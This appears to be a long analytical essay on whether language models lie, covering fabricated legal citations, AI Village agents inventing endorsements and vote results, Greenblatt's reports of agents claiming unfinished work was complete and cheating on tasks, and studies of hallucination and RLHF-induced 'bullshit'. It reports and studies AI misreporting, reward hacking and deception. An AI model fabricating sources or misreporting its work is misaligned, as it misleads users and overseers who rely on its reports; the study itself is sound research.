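A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if an opponent or judge notices it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. The database does not include briefs in which a model's citations were all correct, or those in which a lawyer deleted the bad ones before filing, and nobody knows how many false citations went unchallenged. Dividing 2,334 by the number of court filings in the world would therefore not give a model's error rate.

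Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. A change in the number of cases could reflect a change in the models, but also in how many lawyers use them, how careful those lawyers are, or how many judges look out for fakes. If lawyers used AI more during 2026, a real fall in cases would be encouraging, because it would mean that fewer fabrications went uncaught per use, whether the models or the lawyers had improved. The research papers show a rise with no sign of levelling off, but this does not contradict the apparent decline in the courts, which began after those data stop in August 2025.

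### State v. Smith

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that do not exist. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain where they came from. She said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the accompanying arguments, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations came from, because lawyers must verify their sources whether or not they use AI.

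Axis Intelligence, which publishes a tracker of AI failures, nevertheless listed the case as one of 48 documented incidents. Its entry correctly reported the lawyer's denial but named generative AI as the system involved. Axis's own rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. As part of its screening, a model must quote the judgment exactly, but an exact quotation may not support the category assigned to the case. The news site newswire.nz, which spotted the discrepancy and wrote the article that Newsroom America carried, could not determine whether software or a human editor had made the mistake.

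The lawyer's denial does not prove that AI played no part, and the same court had good reason to be sceptical of such explanations. Earlier in 2026 it took up a divorce appeal, *Prososki v. Regan* (FindLaw), to deal with numerous false citations and quotations that the opposing side blamed on AI. The court described the brief only as "potentially AI-generated", according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). It also found that the explanations given by the lawyer in that case "lack credibility", according to Mealey's *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer; Explanation For Errors 'Lacks Credibility'* (2026). In April it suspended him after he admitted using AI, according to Jimenez, who writes for a divorce-law website.

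Even with an admission, a tracker can easily overstate what the model invented. Jimenez's summary describes 57 of the brief's 63 citations as fabricated by AI, but his own breakdown counts 57 defective citations, of which only four were entirely fabricated cases. Recording 57 invented cases would therefore be wrong, and adding the two from *State v. Smith* would attribute them to a model when nobody has shown that a model invented them.

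## The case that models lie and that training taught them to

A court record or a reference list can show that a citation is false, but not what the model represented as true when it wrote the citation. People who accuse models of lying rely instead on conversations and the logs of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own. They claim that models produce some falsehoods knowingly and that RL taught them to do so, though either claim could be true without the other.

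### The argument from the scanned article

The critic who tried to get quotations from Sam Adams's scanned article made his case in several separate comments. Put together, it has four premises:

1. The invented quotations were what he wanted. They looked exactly like the evidence he had asked for.
2. The model had signs that it could not read the file, or at least that its sentences were not actual quotations.
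3. It did not tell him this, although he obviously would have wanted to know.
4. When he insisted on actual quotations, it produced more invented ones.

He concluded that the model's behavior was closer to lying than to a mistake. He wrote that occasional random inventions would have been fine, but this model had "hallucinated in a way that was obviously optimized to look good to me".

The critic's argument depends mostly on the claim that the model had signs of trouble. Without them, a faulty memory would explain the rest. His evidence for the signs is indirect. ChatGPT detected the problem when Garriga-Alonso repeated the request, so the critic's model probably had the same information. But nobody in the discussion could see the chain of thought from the critic's conversation, and the critic himself put "knew" in quotation marks.

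Even if the critic's model registered that the file was unreadable, that would not show that it lied. Not mentioning this is an omission, which the traditional definition of lying excludes. The possible lie is the claim that Adams wrote the sentences, and it is a lie only if the model represented the sentences as invented. A model that cannot read a PDF might still find the article's words on the web, as GPT-5.1 Thinking did, or produce sentences from memory without representing them as false.

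### Why the critic prefers "lying" to "hallucination"

Another participant objected that "hallucination" was enough to explain the case, because any invented answer to a request for quotations will look like suitable quotations. The critic was willing to call the invented quotations "sycophantically adversarial selective hallucinations", but thought "lying" was a better description and "more predictive of what LLMs will do in similar situations".

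The two words suggest different things about the model's reasoning. As the critic understood it, a model that hallucinates the contents of a file thinks it has read the file. He had bet that the hidden reasoning would show that the model knew it hadn't. In Garriga-Alonso's test, the reasoning showed that the model knew it couldn't read the file, but not that it knew it was inventing the contents.

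When he asked models for the source of a doubtful quotation, they usually cited another made-up source. Sometimes they conceded that the wording might not be real but insisted that the underlying point was true, when it was not. He described similar behaviour in programming, where an agent with a task that was too hard might struggle for more than five minutes and over 100,000 tokens, then leave a function unwritten or substitute placeholder data, and announce that the feature worked. The programming case is stronger evidence of lying than the quotations, because the agent's failed attempts are in the text it is working from, so ignorance is a poor explanation for leaving them out of the report.

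The choice of word therefore affects what a careful user would check. Someone who expects ordinary errors will be most suspicious of obscure facts, while someone who expects lying will be most suspicious when an honest answer would be disappointing, even if the facts are simple. This could happen when an upload fails, a search finds nothing or a task is beyond the model's ability.

The critic thought it was obvious that the model was not trying very hard to do what he wanted or to avoid lying. None of this looked to him like a long-term plan to deceive people, and he allowed that there might be some self-deception in it.

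He linked the behaviour to training by observing that the inventions looked like answers that would earn a high reward in RL if they were real. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, Mowshowitz had made a broader version of this argument in response to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had pointed out that pretrained models were misaligned too and that developers had used RL as part of the remedy. Mowshowitz replied that a pretrained model is aligned only with probability, and that reasoning agents with full RL training will very often "reward hack", or find ways to score well without doing what the developer intended. If Patel is right, the claim that RL causes lying is too broad and has to be narrowed to what particular graders reward.

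### Self-serving falsehoods in the AI Village

Another participant took a view between the critic's and that of those who saw only mistakes, but noted that agents' false statements tended to be self-serving. He pointed to the AI Village, a project that gives models from several companies their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat, and sets them open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025), Tekofsky examined what 16 of these models had told people and each other over dozens to hundreds of hours of running time.

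Much of her evidence comes from about 300 emails that four Claude models tried to send over two weeks. The emails went to games journalists and charities, promoting a daily puzzle game and a website that checked people's eligibility for benefits. Most contained false statements. The models had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone.

One charity, Heifer International, sent separate rejections to two of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that the charity had read and reviewed the website, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the site, and Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer had validated it and was deploying it globally. Opus 4.1's memory file contained both the rejection it had received and Sonnet's more flattering account. Tekofsky found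 no stated intention to exaggerate, and thought the most obvious explanation was "doublethink", meaning that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

The Heifer story began with a misunderstanding, but the false claims about the puzzle game had no similar excuse. Most of the Claude models wrote accurate emails at first and started making things up after five or ten. Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers already used the game as a warm-up. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added testimonials from such teachers and made-up engagement figures. The only reason in its chain of thought was that growth figures would "demonstrate relevance".

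Among the other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails and OpenAI's o3 sent none. But when users asked o3 for the results of a vote on whether it should keep leading a project, it reported a result in its own favour without checking, although nine of the 13 votes were against it. It also tended to make up placeholder data when it could not find the real data, and later treated them as genuine, apparently because its compressed memory no longer recorded that they were fake. When a model does this, the invention is deliberate, but the later use of the data is more like an honest error.

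As of November 2025, Tekofsky had not noticed any case in which an agent stated in its chain of thought that it intended to lie and then did so. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026), she reported that the project had since systematically searched 109,000 summaries of agents' chains of thought and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did so. For example, agents gave fake web addresses or reported actions they had never taken.

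These 64 cases are the best evidence in the Village for lying in the ordinary sense. They amount to about one summary in 1,700, but that is not the rate at which agents lie, because many summaries must come from moments when an agent had nothing to lie about, such as when it was clicking a button or waiting for a page to load. The count also leaves out falsehoods with no stated intention, such as those about Heifer, and a summary may omit an intention that was in the full text. Tekofsky calls the Village an existence proof, not a controlled experiment. It ran only one copy of each model, and that copy's accumulated memories could shape its behaviour. She also found the agents of late 2025 more truthful than those from earlier in the year.

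The evidence that falsehoods tend to be self-serving is weaker, because Tekofsky gives examples without counting how many false statements helped the agent and how many did not. Promotional emails are also a biased sample. Nearly everything in them favours the sender, so a model that merely imitated them would invent favourable facts. Some inventions also harmed the agents. o3 once claimed to have a contact list of 93 people for an event, the other agents believed it, and the group lost more than eight hours to a list that did not exist.

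*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested a situation closer to the critic's. It gave agents tasks they could not complete, with ordinary instructions that did not encourage deception. The agents frequently guessed, simulated results or silently switched to another source, and then returned confident answers. Several created a file and passed it off as one they had downloaded. The researchers found such behaviour in all the agents they tested and call it deception, but the label covers very different things. GPT-5.1 Thinking silently switched sources with Adams's article, and its quotations were real. Disguising a homemade file as a download is much harder to explain as an innocent mistake.

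### Greenblatt's narrower claim

The most detailed account from a single user of this kind of behaviour is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It mainly describes his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded. Greenblatt wrote that the models oversold their work, played down or left out problems, and claimed to have finished when they clearly had not.

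In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling several operations at once, so that a user could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had carried out the conversion, it said it had not. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up some new machines, received error messages saying the script had failed, and reported only that the task was done.

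He saw cheating as well as omission, especially from Opus 4.6. When he had a model combine several solutions to a problem and describe how they differed, it did not clearly point out that one got its high score by brazenly cheating, though it told him immediately when he asked. On some kinds of very hard tasks, he saw cheating well over half the time, but he was unsure how widely this applied.

Greenblatt found that when he asked the model "did you complete the full instructions?", it typically gave an immediate and honest no. He thought it was good that the model did not lie when asked, but that its answer also implied it might have known "at some level" that the work was unfinished. He did not think this settled whether the model had known while it was writing its report. A model that rereads its work in response to a pointed question may discover the gap only then.

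Greenblatt's overall judgement is more cautious than the critic's. He had not seen AI models, or at least Anthropic's, lie "directly, clearly, and in an obviously intentional way". But one of his examples comes close. To stop Opus 4.5 from quitting early, he set up a check that let it finish only after it output a sentence saying, in effect, that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through an entire checklist. It sometimes output the sentence when this was untrue, which he calls "clearly a lie". The model may have output the sentence to end the session, without trying to make anyone believe it, in which case the two remarks are compatible.

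He also wrote that he would consider a human colleague who behaved like these models pathologically dishonest, but warned that traits which go together in people may not go together in AI. His experience is unusual in other ways, because he often gives models very difficult projects, leaves them to run for a long time without supervision, and sets tasks whose results are hard to check. He expects such problems to be less common when a programmer works closely with a model on routine code. None of his detailed examples involves an invented quotation, so applying his conclusions to the critic's PDF requires assuming that the same tendency explains both.

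### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that the models have a fairly general tendency to make their work appear successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. He calls this apparent-success-seeking. He thinks most of the behaviour may come from a jumble of habits that happened to score well in training, together with motivated reasoning and sincere confabulation, so the model need not have a single goal of looking good. He compares these habits to subconscious drives, and does not think the model is deliberately sabotaging the user's project.

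He expects that the main cause is RL on tasks that graders cannot easily check, where a model that hides a failure can score as well as one that succeeds. The parts that models skipped were typically harder and more likely to go visibly wrong, which is what he would expect if training had rewarded them for avoiding obvious failures and not mentioning what they had skipped. But he infers this from the models' behaviour and did not compare a model before and after RL. He also acknowledges that for many of his examples it is unclear how much of the problem is due to motivation and how much to a lack of capability.

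If Greenblatt's account is right, it would explain the critic's experience without requiring a lie. A model with the habits he describes would tend to supply a polished quotation, which looks like success, rather than admit that the file is unreadable, which looks like failure. It would do this whether or not anything inside it marked the words as invented. This makes his theory easier to defend than the accusation of lying, but it also makes the behavior he describes harder to tell apart from bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Greenblatt wrote that models often seemed to be "just bullshitting" on conceptual and writing tasks, which are very hard to check, though he suspected that this had partly separate causes.

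### Pushback from laboratory staff

An employee of an AI laboratory, who admitted to being one of the people Greenblatt was arguing against, replied at length in the comments under the essay. The employee accepted most of Greenblatt's observations and now thought the behaviour was more common than they had previously believed. They went further than Greenblatt in writing that models were sometimes "outright lying about what they did".

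The disagreement was about what kind of problem this is. According to the employee, current models misrepresent their work because of simple learned habits, not strategically or persistently. The employee said they generally admit mistakes when asked, and do not figure out how their training works in order to exploit it, scheme against their developers, or deliberately cover up mistakes. A few years earlier, many safety researchers had thought models this capable might do such things. The employee thought it was good news that they don't, and that people in the field had been slow to acknowledge this.

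Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including that models generally admit mistakes. He was somewhat surprised that models that cheat this much don't cover their tracks more often, and that they confess so readily. He was less sure that they never hide anything on purpose. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had done things that made their mistakes less visible, which he suspected were "partially intentional", but he had seen no serious cover-up. He also thought that some OpenAI models had reasoned about how to please the grader. He doubted that outsiders would know if a model hid its mistakes only very rarely.

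Another commenter cited a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 in which a model did answer a direct question falsely. A version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, had never started part of a task. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model made up technical details and said that checking on the work would delay it further. The laboratory employee replied that the examples in that part of the system card came from various versions of the model, not necessarily the final one. The employee conceded that early versions had in rare cases tried to hide mistakes, but did not believe that the final version still did. The employee called one such example, in Mythos Preview's own system card, "terrifying".

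The Mythos example is closer to a lie than anything Greenblatt reported from his own use, because the model gave a false answer about its own work, and that answer discouraged the user from finding out the truth. But only the model's internal reasoning could rule out the possibility that it had lost track of what it had started.

A third participant agreed with the employee that overselling was a real but observable problem, and that developers were making progress on it, though not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes of AI use. This commenter saw no sign yet of models secretly pursuing their own aims, and thought researchers should concentrate on detecting such models if they appeared. Greenblatt agreed that current models were very unlikely to be scheming, but did not count on there being clear evidence if that changed.

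### What the view has to show

Apparent-success-seeking could exist even if models never lie, since a habit of looking successful does not require the model to represent its statements as false. The stronger view, that models lie about quotations because RL taught them to, needs evidence on each of these points:

1. When a model writes an invented quotation, something in its workings already marks the words as not coming from the source. An admission afterwards is not enough.
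2. The model produces the quotation so that the user will believe it. It might, for example, invent more when the user seems unable to check, or present as genuine a sentence that it has just described in its reasoning as made up.
3. This happens when people ask chatbots for sources in ordinary use, and not only when agents run unsupervised on tasks at the limit of their ability.
4. RL makes it more common. The same model should fabricate more after RL than before it on the same requests, and the increase should be larger when the grader could not check the sources.
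5. For the claim that current models lie in most of their responses, statements that meet the first two conditions must appear in more than half of the responses in a fair sample. Neither the 64 cases from the AI Village nor Greenblatt's hardest tasks provide such a sample.

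## The case that invented quotations are errors or indifference, not lies

Some people who deny that models lie about quotations think that a model that invents one has made a mistake. Others think that it produced the sentence without regard to whether anyone had written it, which is worse than a mistake but not a lie.

### Why an invented quotation would suit the user anyway

The critic with the scanned magazine article was struck by how well the invented quotations suited him. Another participant in the discussion replied that a mistake would look the same. Models often invent the results of software tools, this participant wrote, even when they are not chatting with anyone. A model that invents the output of a weather service will write something like a weather report, and a model that invents the contents of a PDF will write what the PDF might realistically contain, given the conversation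 so far. The critic had told the model what he was looking for, so a likely quotation would also be a convenient one.

This is a good reply to the argument from convenience. A convenient quotation is evidence of lying only if a lying model would produce one more often than a mistaken model would. If both would produce one 95 times in 100, seeing one doesn't make lying any more likely.

An invented quotation that suited the user but not the document would be stronger evidence of lying. Adams wrote his article to accuse intelligence officials of undercounting the enemy, but a model might still supply a sentence in which he defended the official figures if a user asked for one. Even that would not be conclusive, because people who ask for a quotation usually have some reason to think it exists, so the request itself makes it more likely that the quotation exists. A tester would have to compare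 the sentence with what the model invents when asked neutrally what Adams thought of the figures.

The critic's best reply is that the argument explains which quotation the model invented, but not why it invented one. "I can't read this file" is also a likely response to an unreadable file, and the free version of ChatGPT gave it immediately when Garriga-Alonso tried. The error view therefore needs a further step, perhaps that the model first invented a successful result from its PDF reader and then quoted from that result as if it were the article. If so, the full record of the conversation, including the hidden parts, would contain the invented result.

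### Knowing on reflection

Garriga-Alonso thought models know their quotations are not real "on reflection, but not as they're doing it". He compared the behaviour to fumbling and stuttering. He accepted that making up quotations is literally dishonest, but denied that it is deliberate deception. But he thought a coding agent was lying when it disabled tests and pretended to have solved the problem, though he believed the latest models rarely did this.

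A commenter on Mowshowitz's article about o3 suggested how a model could know something only when asked. A model stores different pieces of knowledge in different internal features, and each prompt activates only some of them. For example, a model asked for a young child's thoughts may write something far too sophisticated, then correctly answer no when asked whether a child would think like that. Few people would conclude that it had lied about the child. According to the commenter, a model knew its answer was wrong only if the features holding the right answer were active while it wrote the wrong one, and nobody can establish that without tools for looking inside the model.

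The critic's experience is a problem for Garriga-Alonso's view. When he asked models for the source of a doubtful quotation, which should have made them reflect, they usually cited another invented source. Supporters of the error view can answer that a model continues the conversation, including its own earlier mistakes, which researchers call snowballing. This would also explain why the critic got worse results once a model had taken a position. But snowballing makes it harder to say what counts as reflection, because the question "Where does this quotation come from?" presupposes that the quotation is real. If Garriga-Alonso is right, models should admit to inventing quotations much more often when asked "Is this quotation real?"

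### Rare facts and why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of the error view. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. They argue that a model can produce false statements for purely statistical reasons, even if its training text contains no errors.

One of their examples is a fabricated citation. They asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT gave the right university but a wrong title and the year 2002. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, gave another wrong title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles sound like dissertations in his field.

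Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing the task of generating a statement with the task of classifying a given statement as valid or erroneous. Generating is in a certain sense at least as hard as classifying, because a model that reliably generates valid statements must implicitly rule out the erroneous ones.

To make this precise, they turn any language model into a classifier. They take a set of plausible statements, some valid and some erroneous, and count the erroneous ones. If there are 1,000 of them, the classifier labels a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/1,000. They then imagine testing the classifier on a mixture that is half valid statements from the training distribution and half randomly chosen errors. For a model that has only been through pretraining, which researchers call a base model, they prove that:

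error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of erroneous ones. For facts such as birthdays, V/E is tiny, because each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the share of the training distribution those statements make up.

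The formula includes a factor of 2 because half the test statements are valid. A model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones at all will therefore misclassify about 50 percent of the statements. The formula then gives an error rate close to 100 percent for generating birthdays, provided δ is small.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements it labels valid, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, which training rewards. But a model can avoid errors by giving up calibration, for example by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by answering only from a fixed database and a calculator. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue, against a common claim, that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

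### A worked example with rare references

Kalai and colleagues also prove a more specific result about arbitrary facts, which are facts that nobody can work out from a pattern. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary because nobody can work it out from their name, whereas someone who knows the rules of spelling can spell a new word. The name of the journal that published an obscure article is almost as arbitrary, although the article's title indicates the field.

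Suppose a small collection of text contains ten statements about where articles were published. Four are about one famous article, three are about another, and the other three are each about a different obscure article. Three of the ten statements, or 30 percent, are about articles mentioned only once. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate.

The singleton rate, the share of items seen exactly once, is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be one not seen at all, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. In this collection, there is roughly a 30 percent chance that the next statement will be about an article the model has never seen. A calibrated base model imitates text that gives an answer, so it will usually give one for such an article too, and it can only guess. The singleton rate estimates how many facts are missing, and the model may well remember some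 of the facts it saw once.

For a model trained on N examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and ln is the natural logarithm. With ten examples, the third term is about 15, so the formula gives no useful minimum error rate. If there are 1,000 possible journals, m is 999. With ten million examples and the same 30 percent singleton rate, the second term is about 0.002 and the third about 0.042, so the error rate is at least 25.6 percent if δ is zero. With a billion examples, the minimum rises to 29.3 percent. More text lowers the minimum only if it also lowers the singleton rate.

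Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly as high as it could be, because an efficient method can stay calibrated while making errors at a rate only slightly above the singleton rate.

The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from the possibilities, and one way of writing it. Real quotations aren't picked at random, because an author's style and argument make some sentences more likely than others, though they rarely determine the exact wording. Still, the result fits the observation that models rarely get widely repeated facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday.

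The theory also has a weak definition of truth. It grew out of Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact in that paper is a statement that belongs to the distribution of training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one, and a famous misquotation that Wikipedia repeated would count as a fact. The 2025 paper avoids this by dividing statements into valid and erroneous ones and assuming that the training text contains only valid ones.

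### What the statistics leave out

The critic used a thinking model that OpenAI had trained well beyond the base model, and the theorem does not show that such a model must invent anything. Kalai and colleagues argue separately that invention survives later training because most tests score a wrong guess no lower than "I don't know".

His complaint was also about more than rare facts. The software can check during the conversation whether a scan contains readable text, so the rarity of Adams's article in the training data would not explain a failure to report an unreadable scan.

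Anyone who uses the theory to defend models' honesty faces a further difficulty, because a model that doesn't know the right answer may still have good evidence that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 7 March (or 3 July), 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A model that sincerely misremembered the date would probably give the same wrong answer each time. Three different dates look like guesses, and the instructions had ruled out guessing.

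Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff on written exams, giving plausible answers in which they have little confidence. Bluffing students know they are unsure, so the comparison suggests indifference rather than error.

### Frankfurt's bullshitter

Frankfurt (1988), in *On Bullshit*, a reprint of his 1986 essay, thought that bullshit was closer to bluffing than to lying. In one of his examples, Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied in disgust that she didn't know what a run-over dog felt like. On Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein objected that she had offered a description without trying to get it right, not that she had lied or made a careless mistake.

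A liar must think he knows what is true, and for the lie to work, he must fit it around whatever else his audience knows. A bullshitter has more freedom and can fake the context too. The fake terminal output that o3 produced to support its story about a prime number fits this description well.

Frankfurt also held that bullshit need not be false. He compared it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy but is still wrong because of how someone made it. In his view, the bullshitter always misrepresents what he is up to, even when he gets the facts right. The two genuine sentences that GPT-5.1 Thinking gave Garriga-Alonso come close to this, since a user would naturally have assumed that they came from the uploaded PDF.

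One participant in the discussion with the critic made a similar point by comparing models to small children. A small child asked about a missing cookie says no because that answer postpones trouble. The child can do this without a concept of truth, while making up a story to mislead someone takes more development. The participant thought that models were at the earlier stage, producing whatever had earned approval, and had not yet robustly learned the harder skill of honest calibration.

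### Is everything a chatbot writes bullshit?

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's idea to chatbots in their 2024 article *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They define bullshit in general as anything produced with indifference to its truth. Hard bullshit is also intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, while soft bullshit is not.

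"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, which aims to produce text that resembles human writing. Either way, it is indifferent to whether its statements are true. The paper acknowledges that a rock has no intention to convey the truth either, but answers that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks as if it makes claims.

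They are less certain about hard bullshit. They suggest that if imitating human speech counts as an intention, then ChatGPT is trying to pass itself off as a normal partner in conversation. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it implies that the model's perception has gone wrong. The same process produces true and false statements, so on their account a chatbot is bullshitting even when it is right.

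The argument was stronger for the chatbots of 2024 than it is for thinking models, because it assumes that developers design these systems to be convincing and not accurate. That is a fair description of pretraining, but reinforcement learning on mathematics and code also trains a model to be accurate, at least on those tasks. The argument could still hold for quotations.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, defines bullshitting in a way that allows for this. On her view, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its answer is true. Models can do this, but with suitable guardrails they don't have to. Whether a particular model does so on a particular task is therefore an empirical question. When GPT-5.1 Thinking kept searching until it found text that Adams had actually written, it was doing something like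 the assessment Fisher describes.

### Measuring indifference

*Machine Bullshit*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, tries to turn Frankfurt's idea into a number. The researchers compare what a model claims with what it seems to believe. To estimate its belief, they put a separate multiple-choice question to the model and record the probability it gives to the answer "true", a number p between 0 and 1. They record the claim as y, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The Bullshit Index is:

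BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it asserts, μ₀ is its average belief in those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, q is the share of statements it asserts, and r is the correlation between belief and claim. If belief and claim are unrelated, r is 0 and the index is 1.

In this made-up example, four speakers have the same beliefs about four statements but make different claims:

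| Belief that the statement is true | Honest speaker | Consistent liar | Indifferent speaker | Occasional liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | asserts | denies | asserts | asserts |
| 0.8 | asserts | denies | denies | asserts |
| 0.2 | denies | asserts | denies | asserts |
| 0.1 | denies | asserts | asserts | denies |
| Correlation r | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Bullshit Index | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.35 |

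The honest speaker and the consistent liar get the same low score because both keep track of the truth, but they differ in the sign of r. A model that asserts a false statement it believes also scores low, because its claim matches its belief. The index therefore separates some hallucinations that are errors from others that are bullshit.

An occasional liar is harder to classify, because someone who is honest about three statements and lies about one gets an intermediate score that a partly indifferent speaker could also get. Most real liars lie only when it suits them, which moves r towards 0 rather than −1. The formula doesn't work for a car dealer who praises every car, good or bad, because he asserts everything and there are no denials to average.

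### What preference training did to the score

Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people rate highly. They tested two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

The models played shopping assistants. A customer could see the prices of three products and asked about a feature, such as whether a television had an OLED screen. The assistant had a list of product details that the customer could not see. For the cheapest product, the researchers either listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left this open. This gave 3,600 scenarios. Another language model judged whether the assistant had claimed the product had the feature.

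For Llama-3-8b, the share of answers claiming that the cheapest product had the feature changed as follows:

| What the assistant's list showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b showed the same pattern. In cases where the list showed the feature was missing, its false claims rose from 18.8 to 70.9 percent. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers concluded that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. Meanwhile, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent.

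Even after RLHF, the models did not ignore the facts completely. A wholly indifferent model would have claimed a feature equally often whether its list showed the feature as present or missing, but Llama-3-8b was still about 30 percentage points less likely to claim a feature when the list showed it as missing.

The researchers also looked for four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", claims without evidence, and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. All four became more common after RLHF. In the shopping scenarios, paltering and unsupported claims each rose by more than 55 percent, but on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with a hundred kinds of assistant, each of the four rose by only about 8 to 10 percent. These categories are rather subjective, and human raters agreed with one another only slightly, although the judging model matched the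 majority of them 70 to 90 percent of the time.

In a separate test on that broader set, the researchers told ordinary chatbots to reason step by step before answering, and the answers contained more empty rhetoric and paltering. Unsupported claims, the category closest to invented sources, rose by 16.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70b. This is weak evidence about thinking models such as GPT-5.1 Thinking, which are trained to reason rather than just told to.

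The study gives good evidence that training for immediate satisfaction can make a model's claims depend less on what it believes. None of its scenarios required a quotation or a reference, and both models in the before-and-after comparison were small. The training also rewarded pleasing a customer, not answering a mathematics problem correctly.

### When indifference is also lying

The critic can also use the shopping experiment. In some cases, the assistant claimed that a feature was there even though the list it had been given showed that it was missing. A human salesperson who did that would be lying, whatever their attitude to truth in general.

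Frankfurt eventually accepted that a statement can be both bullshit and a lie. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, quote a later remark of his about advertisers. He presumed that they generally decide what to say without caring what is true, so their advertisements are bullshit, but that some also know a claim about their product is false and are therefore lying too. Evidence that a model is indifferent to the truth is therefore not enough to rule out lying. One would also have to show that it did not represent the particular statement as false.

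Stokke and Fallis explore a test for recognising when lying and bullshitting overlap. Louise wants to sell a traveller an umbrella, so she tells him that it is always raining in Chicago, although she believes the opposite. If she had believed it, she would still have said it for the same reason. Jerry falsely says that he is having dinner with his mother, to get out of an invitation. If he really had been, he would have said so because it was true. On this test both are lying, but only Louise is also bullshitting.

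The critic describes the model as supplying whatever would look good to him, which resembles what Louise did. Someone who calls the model a bullshitter could accept that description but would still disagree with the critic about whether the model, like Louise, believed that what it wrote was false.

The shopping experiment does not quite settle that, even for the models it tested. The researchers measured belief by asking a separate question, which showed what the model would answer when asked directly but not what it represented while writing its sales pitch. Garriga-Alonso's distinction between knowing on reflection and knowing at the time applies here too.

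### Observations that would separate the three

Researchers could learn a good deal from a document whose contents they control. They could ask a model for a sentence supporting some claim, and give it one of three files. One contains such a sentence, another is readable but contains none, and the last is an unreadable scan that makes the software return an error message. The three accounts predict different results:

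| Account | Supporting sentence in the file | No supporting sentence | Unreadable scan with an error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Copies it, with occasional slips | Usually reports that there is none | Usually reports the problem |
| Indifference | Supplies a suitable sentence, real or invented | Supplies one just as readily | Supplies one as if from the file |
| Lying | Copies it accurately | Invents one and presents it as real | Invents one and hides the problem |

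The test would be good at identifying error. A model that copies accurately when it can and reports failure when it can't is trying to get things right, so its remaining inventions are probably mistakes. If its inventions were concentrated in cases where an honest answer would disappoint the user, ordinary error would be a poor explanation.

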